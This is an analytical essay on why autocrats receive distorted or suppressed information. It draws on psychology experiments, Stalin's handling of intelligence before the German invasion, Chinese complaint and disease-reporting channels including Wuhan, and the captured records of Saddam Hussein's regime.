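Experiments suggest that people hold bad news against the person who delivers it, even when they gain nothing by doing so. Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu ran eleven such experiments for *Shooting the Messenger* (2019). In one, participants learned the result of a random draw from somebody who had no influence over it, and they liked that person less if the result was bad. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected and weaker when participants knew that the messenger meant well.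 Disliking a stranger in a laboratory is very different from ruining a minister, but the results suggest that even a ruler who sincerely wants honest advice may come to dislike the people who give it.

### How personal rule could make conformity worse

People who blame dictatorship for bad advice can accept all of this and reply that personalist rule makes each condition worse. *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2007), which models employees competing for promotion, finds that yes-men appear when the supervisor's opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Personalist rulers often broadcast their opinions, and their officials may have years to study them. In the table above, the error in what the ruler learns doubles when the official knows the ruler's guess to within one week instead of two.

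Personalist rulers also face fewer outside checks. A company full of yes-men eventually loses money, and its board can replace the chief executive. In the companies that Park and colleagues studied, boards were more likely to do so when results were poor. Elected governments face auditors, opposition parties and newspapers, although they too have gone to war on bad advice. Nyman and Cummins suggest that a firm can reduce conformity by having a committee evaluate employees, so that a single supervisor's opinion matters less. A personalist ruler has usually abolished any committee with that kind of power or filled it with his own people.

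Harsher penalties can silence even a conscientious adviser, like the minister who knew about the leaking dam. The adviser who puts the chance of an easy war at 63 percent is 26 percentage points more likely to be wrong if he says "hard" than if he says "easy". He might take that extra risk if the penalty for a wrong forecast were a missed promotion, but not if it were prison.

The general on the border is a partial exception, because he conveys more as his aims come closer to the ruler's. A minister who expects to share the ruler's fate has a strong interest in the ruler's choosing correctly, and may be franker than an independent official with his own budget to protect. Rulers may therefore get somewhat more honest advice by surrounding themselves with people who would fall with them. But shared aims do not prevent conformity when an adviser's reputation is at stake. The loyal general wants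 the same outcome as the ruler, and calls the war easy only to keep his trust.

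## The view that rulers are told and do not believe

The flattered chief executives in Park, Westphal and Stern's survey had heard about as much bad news as the others, but they trusted their own judgment too much to blame their strategy. Some writers think rulers, too, often understand an adviser's warning but reject it because it conflicts with something they already believe. They cite Saddam Hussein's beliefs about the United States and Vladimir Putin's about Ukraine. Historians have argued for decades about an earlier case, Joseph Stalin's failure to prepare for the German invasion of 22 June 1941. Russian archives have released many of the reports he received and some of the remarks he wrote on them.

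### Fitting evidence to beliefs

The psychology behind this view comes largely from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argues that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold, and tend to perceive what they expect. They do this more when the evidence is ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. He cites an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed participants some playing cards in the wrong colours, such as a red spade. Participants took longer to recognize these cards than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. After correctly identifying one, they spotted others much faster.

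Jervis doesn't think this is necessarily irrational. No theory fits every fact, and a scientist who gave up a well-supported theory whenever an observation contradicted it would make no progress. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had apparently moved. He thought such movement was implausible, so he crossed out one observation, put a question mark beside the other, and missed the chance to discover Neptune.

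Governments also have reason to doubt what they are told because other states may be trying to deceive them. Jervis points out that a view later proved wrong may have had as much evidence at the time as the correct one. In his account, Winston Churchill was no more open-minded about Hitler than Neville Chamberlain. Each fitted every German action into his theory, and Churchill's happened to be right. Even so, Jervis thinks decision-makers more often err by keeping a theory too long than by dropping it too soon.

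Past success can make a belief harder to change for the same reason. If a ruler's theory has predicted events well, he has good reason to trust it, and that trust affects how he reads the next report. A ruler who has ignored three false alarms has some reason to doubt a fourth alarm, even if it concerns a different danger. Jervis adds that people can more easily hold on to a belief when the evidence against it arrives bit by bit, because they can explain away each piece.

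### What Stalin heard before the invasion

Stalin believed that Hitler would not risk a war on two fronts and would therefore deal with Britain before attacking the Soviet Union. His August 1939 pact with Germany had kept him out of the European war. By one count, 87 separate, credible warnings from several sources contradicted his belief in 1940 and 1941. The figure comes from *What Stalin Knew* (Steury 2006), a review of the book of the same name by David Murphy, a retired CIA officer.

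- **Germany and occupied Europe:** Soviet intelligence began to report Hitler's intentions in December 1940, about two weeks after he signed the order to prepare the invasion. On 17 April 1941 an officer in Prague reported that Germany would attack in the second half of June. His source, a high-ranking German officer, had already earned full trust, according to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* Stalin returned the report with a note in red pencil calling it an English provocation.
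- **Tokyo:** Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with sources in the German embassy, reported on 1 June that the invasion would begin around 15 June. The documents in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* include a telegram from Tokyo, dated 20 June, on the inevitability of war.
- **Foreign governments:** Churchill sent a warning backed by solid intelligence. On 4 June the Soviet envoy in Hungary passed on what a Slovak diplomat had told him about German preparations, as another telegram in the Presidential Library collection records.
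- **The border:** Close to four million enemy soldiers were gathering there, and German aircraft made hundreds of reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory. Soviet border troops kept a record of the violations, but Stalin ordered his forces not to shoot the aircraft down.

Shortly before the attack, a source in the German air force also warned of it. Stalin wrote an obscene note on the report, calling the source a "disinformer" (Roberts 2018, *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*).

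The Germans gave Stalin other explanations. According to Roberts, their deception campaign persuaded Soviet decision-makers that Hitler would defeat Britain first and would issue an ultimatum demanding territory and political concessions before any attack on the Soviet Union. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler told Stalin that German troops were moving east to escape British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading Britain. Steury acknowledges that some people may doubt the letters are genuine, but finds them hard to dismiss.

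British behaviour also encouraged Stalin's suspicions. When Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess flew to Britain in May 1941 to seek peace, the British spread rumours that he was trying to form an alliance against the Soviet Union. Roberts argues that Stalin was right to detect a British plot to draw him into the war, but Britain's warnings of a German invasion were also true.

### Why more warnings may not help

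A suspicion of this kind can lead a ruler to discount many accurate reports. Suppose a ruler puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent, and five agents then report that one is coming. Each agent would send such a report 80 percent of the time if an attack were coming and 40 percent of the time if not. If the agents work independently, their reports should raise the ruler's estimate to 78 percent.

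Now suppose he also began with a 20 percent suspicion that a foreign power was feeding all his agents the same story, so that they would all report an attack whatever the enemy intended. The five reports then raise the chance of an attack only to 20 percent, while his suspicion of a plot rises from 20 to 86 percent. With ten unanimous reports, the chance of an attack falls to 14 percent, because ten honest agents would probably not all agree. Steury describes Stalin reasoning in a similar way, taking even slight ambiguity or a hint of ulterior motive as further proof of a conspiracy.

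Bar-Joseph (2018), in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, objects that no British plot could explain the German army on the border. He also does not think a reasonable person would have believed that hundreds of proven spies, from Berlin to Tokyo, had suddenly become British tools. But Stalin had a second explanation for the army, that Hitler was massing troops to extract concessions. By attributing the agents' reports to the British and the troop movements to a German bluff, Stalin could account for almost everything he could learn before the invasion.

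Jervis recommends that decision-makers state in advance what evidence would count against their theory. A build-up on the border was a poor test of Stalin's theory, because Hitler would need one for either a bluff or an invasion. The lack of an ultimatum was also a poor test, because one could still come later.

### Was the mistake reasonable?

Murphy and the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky disagree about how good Stalin's reasons were. Murphy documents the warnings at length and, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *What Stalin Knew*, argues that Stalin knew virtually everything for many months before the attack. Steury agrees that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring them, but he thinks Murphy accepts too many reports as warnings of the invasion. For example, the German troop movements of July 1940 may have had nothing to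 do with it.

In *Grand Delusion* (1999), Gorodetsky examines the same intelligence alongside the diplomacy of the time. According to Anderson's review (2000), he argues that the evidence was far from clear and tended to reinforce Stalin's "quite rational assumptions" about Germany. Gorodetsky still blames Stalin for the lack of preparation and for clinging to the hope of appeasing Hitler. In *Stalin and Intelligence*, Holloway also acknowledges inconsistencies in the intelligence Stalin received. He adds that Stalin was later similarly wary of intelligence findings about the American atomic bomb, and rightly so.

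The best evidence for Gorodetsky's position is that British intelligence also thought the German build-up was meant to pressure Moscow before negotiations. He points this out in *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of a later biography of Stalin. Neither the British services nor Churchill fully grasped how likely war was until the end of May. British analysts had no reason to fear Stalin, so people could evidently make this mistake without being afraid of him.

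The comparison with the British does less to excuse Stalin's error in the last three weeks before the invasion, when he held to his view after they had begun to abandon theirs. His own commanders had also moved away from it. Bar-Joseph notes that Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, and Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, wanted to delay war until 1942 as much as Stalin did, but thought war was highly likely in 1941. Their example suggests that the wish for peace was not enough to cause Stalin's error. Bar-Joseph attributes the error to Stalin's personality, particularly his paranoia and his need for certainty. Roberts rejects this explanation and thinks Stalin projected his own rationality onto Hitler.

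Roberts also argues that Stalin doubted the importance of the warnings more than their truth. Soviet commanders expected their frontier defences to hold long enough for the Red Army to counter-attack, so Stalin thought that being wrong about the date would not be disastrous. He also feared that visible preparations would provoke Hitler. A ruler who thinks the chance of attack is 30 percent if he does not mobilize and 60 percent if he does should mobilize only if it would cut the damage from an attack by more than half. Such a ruler might do very little about a warning he half believed. On 21 June Stalin did approve a directive warning that the Germans might attack on the 22nd or 23rd, but it came too late.

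### Whether terror shaped the reports

Much of this intelligence passed through Filipp Golikov before it reached Stalin, and not all of it arrived in its original form. Golikov took over military intelligence in July 1940, after Stalin dismissed Ivan Proskurov. Proskurov had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. It had already shot several earlier heads of the service. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, adds that Stalin had withdrawn and executed many of his best foreign intelligence officers, and that in 1940 Moscow had no contact with its agents in London.

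Golikov had reason to be careful. Steury writes that Golikov suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's preconceptions, and that he prospered. According to HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book, such changes became especially common after Proskurov's dismissal. In a summary of 20 March 1941, which Zhukov quoted in his memoirs, Golikov set out fairly accurate reports of German plans but then dismissed talk of inevitable war that spring as disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence.

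Anderson observes that Stalin's best-informed sources often combined highly accurate information about German deployments with soothing predictions about German intentions. On 2 June Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, described the deployments in great detail but concluded that if Germany did want war with the Soviet Union, this would probably be the result of an agreement with Britain.

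A report like this protects its author. If Germany attacks, he can point to the troop numbers, and if it does not, he has agreed with Stalin. Fear may therefore distort an adviser's conclusions more than the facts he reports, since an invasion would expose a false count of divisions, while a wrong forecast could pass for an honest mistake.

Roberts replies that Stalin disliked contrary reports but never stopped them or insisted that they match his opinions. Bar-Joseph thinks Stalin didn't need to insist, because the people around him tried to guess his views and thought contradicting him would endanger their lives. Both accounts can be true. The facts kept reaching Stalin, but many of the officials who interpreted them for him were afraid.

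By October 1941, Stalin was accepting intelligence that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia, and he moved large numbers of troops west to defend Moscow. His regime was no gentler than it had been in June, and it shot Proskurov that same month. Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott compare the two episodes in a book discussed in *Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), and conclude that Stalin had learned from his mistake. Dahl finds little evidence of learning beyond the fact that Stalin rejected the first set of reports and accepted the second. The episode is also weak evidence that fear mattered little, because the October intelligence was good news, and believing it does not show that Stalin had become better at accepting bad news.

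### Three documents that could separate disbelief from withholding

Historians can distinguish the two faults for a particular warning if they have the agent's raw report, the version officials sent up, and the ruler's recorded response.

| Raw report | Version sent up | Ruler's response | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning | Warning intact | Rejects it | Disbelief |
| Clear warning | Warning missing or weakened | Accepts the reassurance | Withholding, or an official's honest misjudgment |
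| Clear warning | Facts intact, conclusion reassuring | Accepts the conclusion | Possibly both |

The Prague report fits the first row, since Stalin saw the warning and dismissed it in his own handwriting. So does the report from the German air force. A softened version of either report could hardly have provoked such a response. The reports that Golikov suppressed or altered fit the second row, and Beria's report fits the third. Withholding therefore cannot fully explain Stalin's error, although it probably made the error easier to sustain.

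Comparing the first two documents can show that an official changed a warning, but not why. Golikov may have shared Stalin's opinion. Bar-Joseph quotes Golikov's 1965 admission: "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him." This is direct evidence of motive, but Golikov gave it 24 years later, after Nikita Khrushchev had publicly blamed Stalin for ignoring the warnings. The admission also made Golikov look frightened instead of incompetent. Better evidence would be a private note from 1941 in which he took the warnings seriously.

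If a ruler rejects a warning and his officials then begin to soften their reports, his disbelief has probably caused the withholding. But Golikov dismissed the talk of war as disinformation four weeks before Stalin wrote his note on the Prague report. Golikov may have guessed what Stalin thought, or he may have helped persuade him. If he guessed, he acted like the official in Prendergast's model who reports his boss's own guess back to him, and Stalin could have taken the report as independent confirmation.

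Historians lack at least one of the three documents for many of the warnings. Steury calls the published Russian collections selective, and Gorodetsky says much of the archival evidence he used for *Grand Delusion* is closed to researchers again.

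## The view that autocrats can build channels that work

Stalin had spies from Berlin to Tokyo, but their reports reached him through officials who had reason to fear him. A ruler who understands this weakness can try to get around it by having officials watch one another or by listening to people who do not work for him. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues in his book *Dictatorship and Information* that some autocrats have done this well. He uses a wider version of the dictator's dilemma than Wintrobe's. *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'* (Marquis, 2023) explains that autocrats cannot strike the right balance between repression and concessions if they cannot or will not find out who is discontented, in the elite or among the public.

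Dimitrov told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that some dictatorships last a very long time, and that single-party communist regimes outlast every other kind. Dictatorships should be more fragile than this if the dilemma had no solution. He thinks these regimes' sources of information help to explain why they last. Citizens volunteer some of the information, mostly in complaints, and the regime collects the rest on its own initiative.

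One of his main cases is Bulgaria under Todor Zhivkov, who built an extensive system of surveillance. He knew a great deal about popular discontent and knew that members of the Politburo were plotting to remove him, but they still removed him in November 1989. A regime's long survival or its leader's fall is therefore weak evidence of how well informed the leader is. Unlike a personalist ruler, Zhivkov also had a Politburo that could dismiss him, so channels that worked in Bulgaria might work less well under somebody like Saddam Hussein.

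### Rival agencies and informers

A ruler can order several agencies to report on the same thing. A police chief who knows that military intelligence also has informers in his city risks exposure if he hides a riot there, and each service can win favour by reporting what the other missed. Informers inside an office have a similar effect, because an official who doesn't know which of his staff report on him has to be careful with all of them.

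Rivalry between two services works best at exposing secrets that would embarrass one of them. If the news would displease the ruler, both services have the same reason to soften it, and they may even compete to please him. Golikov and Beria both softened such news for Stalin in 1941.

Watchers can also make deals with the people they watch. Pan and Chen (2018) argue in *Concealing Corruption* that secret police and oversight committees mostly fail to provide reliable information for this reason. Suppose a governor pays a police chief 10 a year to ignore his embezzlement, and the ruler would pay the chief 30 once for exposing it. A chief who expects to stay for five years earns 50 by keeping quiet. If the ruler moves police chiefs every two years, the chief earns only 20 by keeping quiet, so he reports the governor.

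China's Qing emperors faced this problem with memorials, the confidential reports that senior local officials sent them. Miao, Noe and Yan (2024) study memorials about natural disasters in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing* and treat each report as a strategic decision. An official who exposed a colleague gave up what he could gain from collusion and risked retaliation.

### Better debate and a better view of the West

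Many dictators seem to get better at understanding foreign governments over time, and some take deliberate steps to improve. Soviet leaders during the Cold War knew that the KGB's reports on the United States were biased, so they relied more on their own impressions from meeting Americans. Singapore kept the same ambassador in Washington for 16 years. Saudi Arabia hired former advisers to Donald Trump to prepare for his visit in 2017.

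These steps carry political risks, and rulers tend to take them only when the risks are low. A ruler who travels to see other countries may be overthrown while he is away. Diplomats who come to know the West well may defect, which has been a severe problem for North Korea.

Frank discussion in the inner circle is harder to arrange. A ruler may prefer relatives or people from his home region because he trusts them more, and they may feel safer disagreeing with him, but they don't always speak frankly. Stalin and Beria were both Georgian, which probably helped Stalin trust Beria, yet in June 1941 Beria told Stalin what he wanted to hear. Hitler met his generals every day, and the stenographic records show that they answered his questions and made specific suggestions but never alerted him to the overall position on the eastern front.

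### Complaints, journalists and permitted protest

Ordinary citizens suffer from an official's misconduct and seldom share in the proceeds, so they have less reason than his colleagues to hide it. In *What the Party Wanted to Know*, Dimitrov examines citizens' complaints in communist Bulgaria as a "barometer of public opinion". He argues that authoritarian governments assess internally how well they govern so they can deal with problems before these threaten the regime. Chinese citizens can complain in person at a Bureau of Letters and Visits, or use telephone hotlines, government websites and mobile apps.

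Journalists at Chinese state media also write restricted reports, known as *neican* or "internal reference", for officials of a certain rank. A reporter can use one to describe a scandal or a riot that no newspaper could print, so leaders find out about it without the public knowing. However, the party controls the outlet he works for. If the outlet belongs to a local government, he may have to report on the people who appoint his editor.

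Protest can be more informative than a complaint because it takes more time and carries more risk. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argues that the Chinese government can benefit from tolerating small local protests, which show it who is seriously discontented. Suppose winning a dispute would be worth 100 to workers who have lost their wages and 10 to workers with a trivial grievance. If the time and risk of protesting are equivalent to a loss of 30 for each worker, only the first group will protest. If they lost nothing by protesting, both groups would do it and the government could not tell them apart. If they lost 200, neither group would protest.

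But the government also gives local officials a reason to prevent these protests. According to Pan and Chen, Chinese officials can lose their chance of promotion if they fail to keep order, however well they do otherwise. A protest that gives Beijing useful information may therefore end the career of the official whose district it happens in.

Lorentzen makes a similar case for investigative journalism. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) summarizes his argument, and an earlier one by Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Sonin, as saying that an autocrat can leave part of the job of monitoring junior officials to the media, at the risk of encouraging mass opposition. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin argued in 2009 that this risk is more worth taking for rulers without oil. An oil-rich ruler can live well even if his officials are bad at their jobs. One who depends on a productive economy needs competent officials,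 and a freer press helps him to find out which ones are failing. (A need for competence may also help to explain why Stalin spared his physicists.)

Suppose freer media would raise a ruler's non-oil income from 100 to 120 but add a 5 percent chance that he loses everything. If he has no oil, freer media would raise his expected income from 100 to 114, so he should allow it. If he also receives 1,000 from oil, freer media would lower his expected income from 1,100 to 1,064, so he should keep the press under control.

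Even a tolerated press reports mainly on people without much power. Lingua Sinica describes an investigation by the Chinese newspaper *Southern Weekly* into township leaders, who run the lowest of China's five levels of government. The newspaper found that official spending at four local restaurants rose from 70,000 yuan in 2022 to nearly 200,000 in 2023, and that officials had gambled inside the police station. In *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, Zhuang (2022) found that local newspapers underreport corruption scandals involving high-level officials from their own province, even though readers are more interested in these scandals. The newspapers underreport them more when the official is well connected.

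Personalist rulers may also have less reason to publish economic data. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* argues that a leader who fears his colleagues can protect himself by publishing it, because rivals hesitate to attack him when the data would make it easier for the public to rise up if the elite starts fighting. Personalist dictators have less to fear from their elites, and the paper finds that they are particularly unlikely to publish it. They could still receive the figures privately, but outsiders couldn't check them.

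### What one Chinese prefecture hid from its province

A complaint has to pass through somebody's office before it reaches a leader who can act on it. In December 2014, an unknown person leaked the emails of the Communist Party's propaganda department in a south central Chinese prefecture that Pan and Chen call J. Prefecture. A prefecture is the level of government between a county and a province. The department's job included monitoring online complaints and reporting them to the province.

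Its staff regularly compiled reports listing the posts that had caused public anger. They sent some of these reports to the provincial propaganda department and kept others inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what the staff knew with what they passed on. Pan and Chen focused on January to November 2014, when the reports contained 1,412 complaints, not counting exact duplicates. They coded by hand whether each complaint accused officials of wrongdoing, such as corruption or violence, and at which level those officials worked. They also used the biographies of the prefecture's leaders to find the counties where at least two of the leaders had been born or had worked.

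| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| A county with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Any other county | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints, including those that accused nobody | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

Accusations against the prefecture made up 5.5 percent of the complaints its staff collected but only 2.9 percent of those the province received. The gap remained when Pan and Chen allowed for other explanations, such as the importance of the issue or whether it was the province's responsibility. The evidence that the prefecture protected favoured counties is weaker, because that effect is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in the regressions.

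The staff sent the province some real complaints and left others out, which is harder to punish than inventing information, as officials do when they inflate economic figures. They had good reason to be selective, because the prefecture's leaders, not the provincial propaganda department, decided whether the head of their department would be promoted. In one post they withheld, citizens alleged that county officers had beaten people for amusement outside a building where officials were holding a conference on petitions and social stability.

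Users had posted 84 percent of these complaints on websites that the prefecture could not censor, so provincial officials could have found them with a search engine. Pan and Chen conclude that the province was not spending the time or money to look. Central authorities may do better. Pan and Chen cite other research showing that posts on the social network Sina Weibo naming officials and mentioning corruption predict later corruption charges by the central government.

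The study covers one prefecture and one channel, and provincial officials may have learned more by telephone or from the police. Nobody can be certain that the emails are genuine, although Pan and Chen think the archive is too large and complex to be fake. They randomly sampled 54 prefectures and found that leaders in 45 of them had similar career incentives, so J. Prefecture is unlikely to be an outlier.

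The results suggest that whether officials pass on bad news depends on who is to blame for it. A leader can learn from complaints about smelly rubbish or bad schools that people are unhappy, and an official can pass them on without accusing himself. An accusation of embezzlement may end his career or his patron's. But the department held back some complaints about discontent too. It was less likely to send up angrier posts, and much less likely to send up grievances that several households shared. The finding about shared grievances is less secure, because only about 5 percent of the complaints concerned a single person or household. The province probably learned what people were unhappy about but underestimated how unhappy they were.

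### The disease-reporting system and Wuhan

China had already built one channel to bypass local officials. In the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, local leaders had been reluctant to share bad news, and this delayed the national response. From 2004, hospitals could enter a patient's details into a computer system that officials in Beijing could read within hours. Doctors could record a disease they did not recognize as "pneumonia of unknown etiology". Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of the national Center for Disease Control (CDC), puts the cost at 730 million yuan in the South China Morning Post's *Why did China’s multimillion-dollar early warning system fail?*

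The system helped with smaller outbreaks. In November 2019 the CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in 2020. National leaders clearly wanted such warnings. Dali Yang points out in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026) that Xi Jinping told officials in January 2018 to stay vigilant against diseases such as SARS, and that the health authorities rehearsed a response to an imported infectious disease in July 2019.

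By late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan were calling local disease control centres about patients with a strange pneumonia, many of them linked to the Huanan seafood market. Tests at several laboratories pointed to a new virus resembling SARS. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports that these results entered the disease-control system but triggered no adequate response. Local centres had counted 25 cases by 30 December, and the earliest of these patients had fallen ill on 12 December.

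Hospitals did not enter these cases in the national system. They needed nobody's permission to do so, but they also answered to local party authorities, and over the years they had come to defer to local health officials about troublesome infections. George Gao, the director of the CDC, learned of the outbreak on 30 December from two urgent directives by Wuhan's health authorities that somebody had leaked on social media. His first team reached the city by the next morning. The NZ Herald says hospitals finally entered some cases on 3 January, but the University of Chicago's *A professor’s unique position helps him unravel the early days* says the system was never activated for the new virus.

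Local officials kept filtering information after Beijing became involved. On 3 January a district official told a hospital to report cases only after superiors had given notice. From the same day, the city counted only patients who had been to the market or in close contact with a patient who had. This excluded many of the cases that would have shown the virus was spreading more widely. For most of the next two weeks officials reported no new infections, and on 9 January they assured a visiting epidemiologist that the illness was much like seasonal flu.

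Some of them may have believed it. Shao Yiming, a virologist at the CDC, told Caixin that Wuhan's leaders seem to have expected the outbreak to fade like earlier bird flu infections. Yang also faults officials and experts for giving too much weight to the market and too little to the possibility that people were infecting one another. Withholding information and honest misjudgment reinforced each other, because officials who expected few cases adopted a rule under which only a small number were identified.

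The faulty channel explains only part of the delay. Beijing learned of the outbreak 18 days after the first listed patient fell ill, and locked down Wuhan 24 days after that. Huang, who studies Chinese health policy, says the more decisive measures came after 20 January. By then leaders had heard from experts who did not depend on Wuhan's officials, including Zhong Nanshan, who had helped identify SARS and whose former students worked in the city. Thailand and Japan had also found cases.

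China has since tried to make bad news safer to report. A law that took effect in November 2025 gives people who report outbreaks some immunity, and a February 2026 measure rewards those who report a major one first. Hospitals must now track visits to fever clinics, and the authorities also monitor online drug sales, which can reveal an outbreak before any doctor reports it. Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled Wuhan. He is least confident about the first days, when nobody is sure what the disease is and local officials can still damage their careers by raising the alarm.

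## Iraq under Saddam Hussein

Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979 and held power until an American-led invasion overthrew him in 2003. He was also prime minister, party leader and commander-in-chief, and nobody in the country could overrule him. The invaders captured tens of millions of pages of his government's documents and thousands of hours of recorded conversations with his inner circle. Historians can use these records to test whether his advisers misled him or he disbelieved them, and the evidence is better than they have for most personalist rulers.

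### Captured papers, tapes and prisoners

Two American investigations drew on this material. Kevin Woods led the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a two-year military study based on captured records and dozens of interviews with senior Iraqis. The Iraq Survey Group, which looked for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction after the invasion, interviewed many of the same people for its 2004 final report, usually called the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer.

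Defeated officers and ministers had good reason to blame Saddam and to say that fear had kept them quiet. Woods's team suspected one former prime minister of some deception because of his part in war crimes. Hindsight also makes such testimony less reliable. The director of military intelligence told the team that most knowledgeable Iraqis had secretly expected the Americans to occupy the country. But when another interviewer asked what he had thought would happen, he replied, "We were more interested in Turkey and Iran."

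The tapes and papers are free of hindsight, but people in the recorded meetings were talking to a man who could have them killed. The records also have large gaps. Saddam gave most of his important orders orally, and the Iraq Survey Group found ashes in government offices, which suggested that officials had burned many of the security files.

### What happened to people who brought bad news

In July 1979 Saddam called the leaders of the ruling Ba'ath Party to a meeting and smoked cigars while his aides announced that they had discovered a plot. The aides named 66 senior members, and guards led them out of the hall. According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, Saddam had all 66 executed. One source adds that the men who replaced them supplied the firing squads. The Iraq Survey Group mentions only the execution of a "number of the leadership".

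In 1982, with the war against Iran going badly, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister, Riyad al-Ani, suggested that he step down temporarily and return after peace was made. Saddam had al-Ani killed and sent the dismembered body to al-Ani's wife. This account comes from al-Ani's relative Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who later ran Iraq's weapons industry. Huwaysh recalled that the other ministers then unanimously insisted that Saddam stay in power. After that, ministers had reason to be wary even when Saddam asked them to be frank.

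Saddam punished some later critics much more harshly than others. One brigadier general spent more than a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones. General Raad Hamdani, who told Saddam in 1995 that Iraq was falling further behind the United States, suffered only public ridicule, and Saddam later promoted him to command a corps of the Republican Guard, the regime's elite force. But an officer could not know beforehand how he would be treated, and the worst stories circulated widely.

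Saddam also chose people for loyalty. He preferred blood relatives as commanders, and his adviser Ali Hasan al-Majid said Saddam was always wary of intelligent people. After American and British bombing in December 1998, Saddam divided Iraq into four regions under trusted party members. One region's military adviser, a former naval officer, had no training in large ground operations but soon had to coordinate the response to the invasion.

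Even Saddam's son kept bad news from him. Late in 2000 Saddam learned that about seventy military vehicles would not run, and told his younger son, Qusay, to deal with them. Republican Guard mechanics said they could repair the vehicles if they had the money, and Qusay gave it to them. His inspector later found the vehicles clean and freshly painted. A second inspection required drivers to move them to the other side of the park, and none would start. Qusay ordered that nobody tell Saddam, because he had already told his father that the vehicles worked.

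The story rests on one former official's account, but it shows how bad news can get past an inspection and still not reach the ruler. Qusay presumably had less to fear than any general, so he may just have been embarrassed, as a manager in an ordinary company would have been.

The Al-Quds Army, a militia, was a much larger deception. Saddam's advisers claimed that it had seven million members, while the Joint Center for Operational Analysis estimates that close to 500,000 people joined. During the invasion, a military adviser inspected an area that was supposed to have 30,000 Al-Quds fighters and found fewer than a tenth of them. Local officials assured him that the others were at home or changing shifts and would be right back.

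### Weapons that did not exist

Saddam could have counted militiamen, but he was much less able to judge claims about new weapons. The Military Industrial Commission, which ran weapons development, listed more than 170 research projects in its report for 2002–2003. One senior official alleged that its leaders were too afraid of Saddam to refuse projects they knew to be impossible. When he asked about progress, they faked plans and designs. A former commander of the navy recalled that the commission had agreed to get him boats and missiles. Three years later, he had no boats, and the commission had built missile launchers but no finished missiles.

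Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said the commission's staff lied to get money and cars out of Saddam. Huwaysh, who ran the commission from 1997, mainly blamed outsiders. He said poorly paid university professors exaggerated their results to win Saddam's favour. Saddam would reward people for ideas backed by flimsy evidence and order the commission to fund them. In late 2002 he told the commission to give a young hacker anything he needed to infect American reconnaissance satellites with a computer virus.

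Both men had an interest in blaming somebody else, but both describe greed as well as fear. A scientist who promised a weapon could get a car immediately and might not have to explain the weapon's failure for years. Economic sanctions also made it harder to succeed honestly. The Iraq Survey Group says lying increased in the 1990s partly because officials couldn't produce results with shrinking resources.

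Saddam encouraged people to bypass their superiors, which should have helped him catch officials who lied. In weapons research, it also let people bring him bad ideas without going through those who could recognize them as bad. In January 2000, a retired defence scientist won his support for a drone over Huwaysh's objections. The project produced two prototypes and, according to Huwaysh, was an expensive failure. Saddam had heard from both men but did not know enough to judge who was right.

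### Why Saddam stopped checking

Saddam knew that his subordinates tended to lie. During the war with Iran, he often visited army units and asked pointed questions. The Iraq Survey Group found that he made fewer such visits as he became more reclusive, particularly after 1998, and relied instead on written reports. Some of the officers who wrote them later admitted that they had misled him about the army's readiness because they feared for their lives.

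Saddam was afraid too. He said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, because the Americans might use a call to locate him. In December 1996 attackers seriously wounded his elder son, Uday. Drivers took ministers to meetings in cars with blacked-out windows and did not tell them where they were. Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan said it sometimes took three days to reach Saddam. These precautions against assassins also made it harder for Saddam to find out when his officials were lying.

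Aziz belonged to a four-member committee that advised Saddam on foreign policy. He said that its chairman, when reporting to Saddam, guessed what he wanted to hear. Al-Majid, another member, supported this approach. When investigators asked al-Majid how Saddam treated people who brought him bad news, he answered, "I don't know." The investigators concluded that al-Majid had never known anyone to bring Saddam bad news.

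Rival security services did not solve the problem either. In 1999 one service complained that the government's ban on hostile websites was hindering its research. It also had too few secret police to watch the ones monitoring other Iraqis' internet use.

### Officials who did not trust an order to cooperate

Saddam also had trouble getting his officials to believe him. Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons of mass destruction in the summer of 1991, but it did not fully account for them to United Nations inspectors. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders could not decide how much to reveal. Other countries were unlikely to lift sanctions if Iraq admitted more, but they would not lift them while it denied everything. Officials disagreed about what to disclose, according to the University of Oxford's summary of one of her talks.

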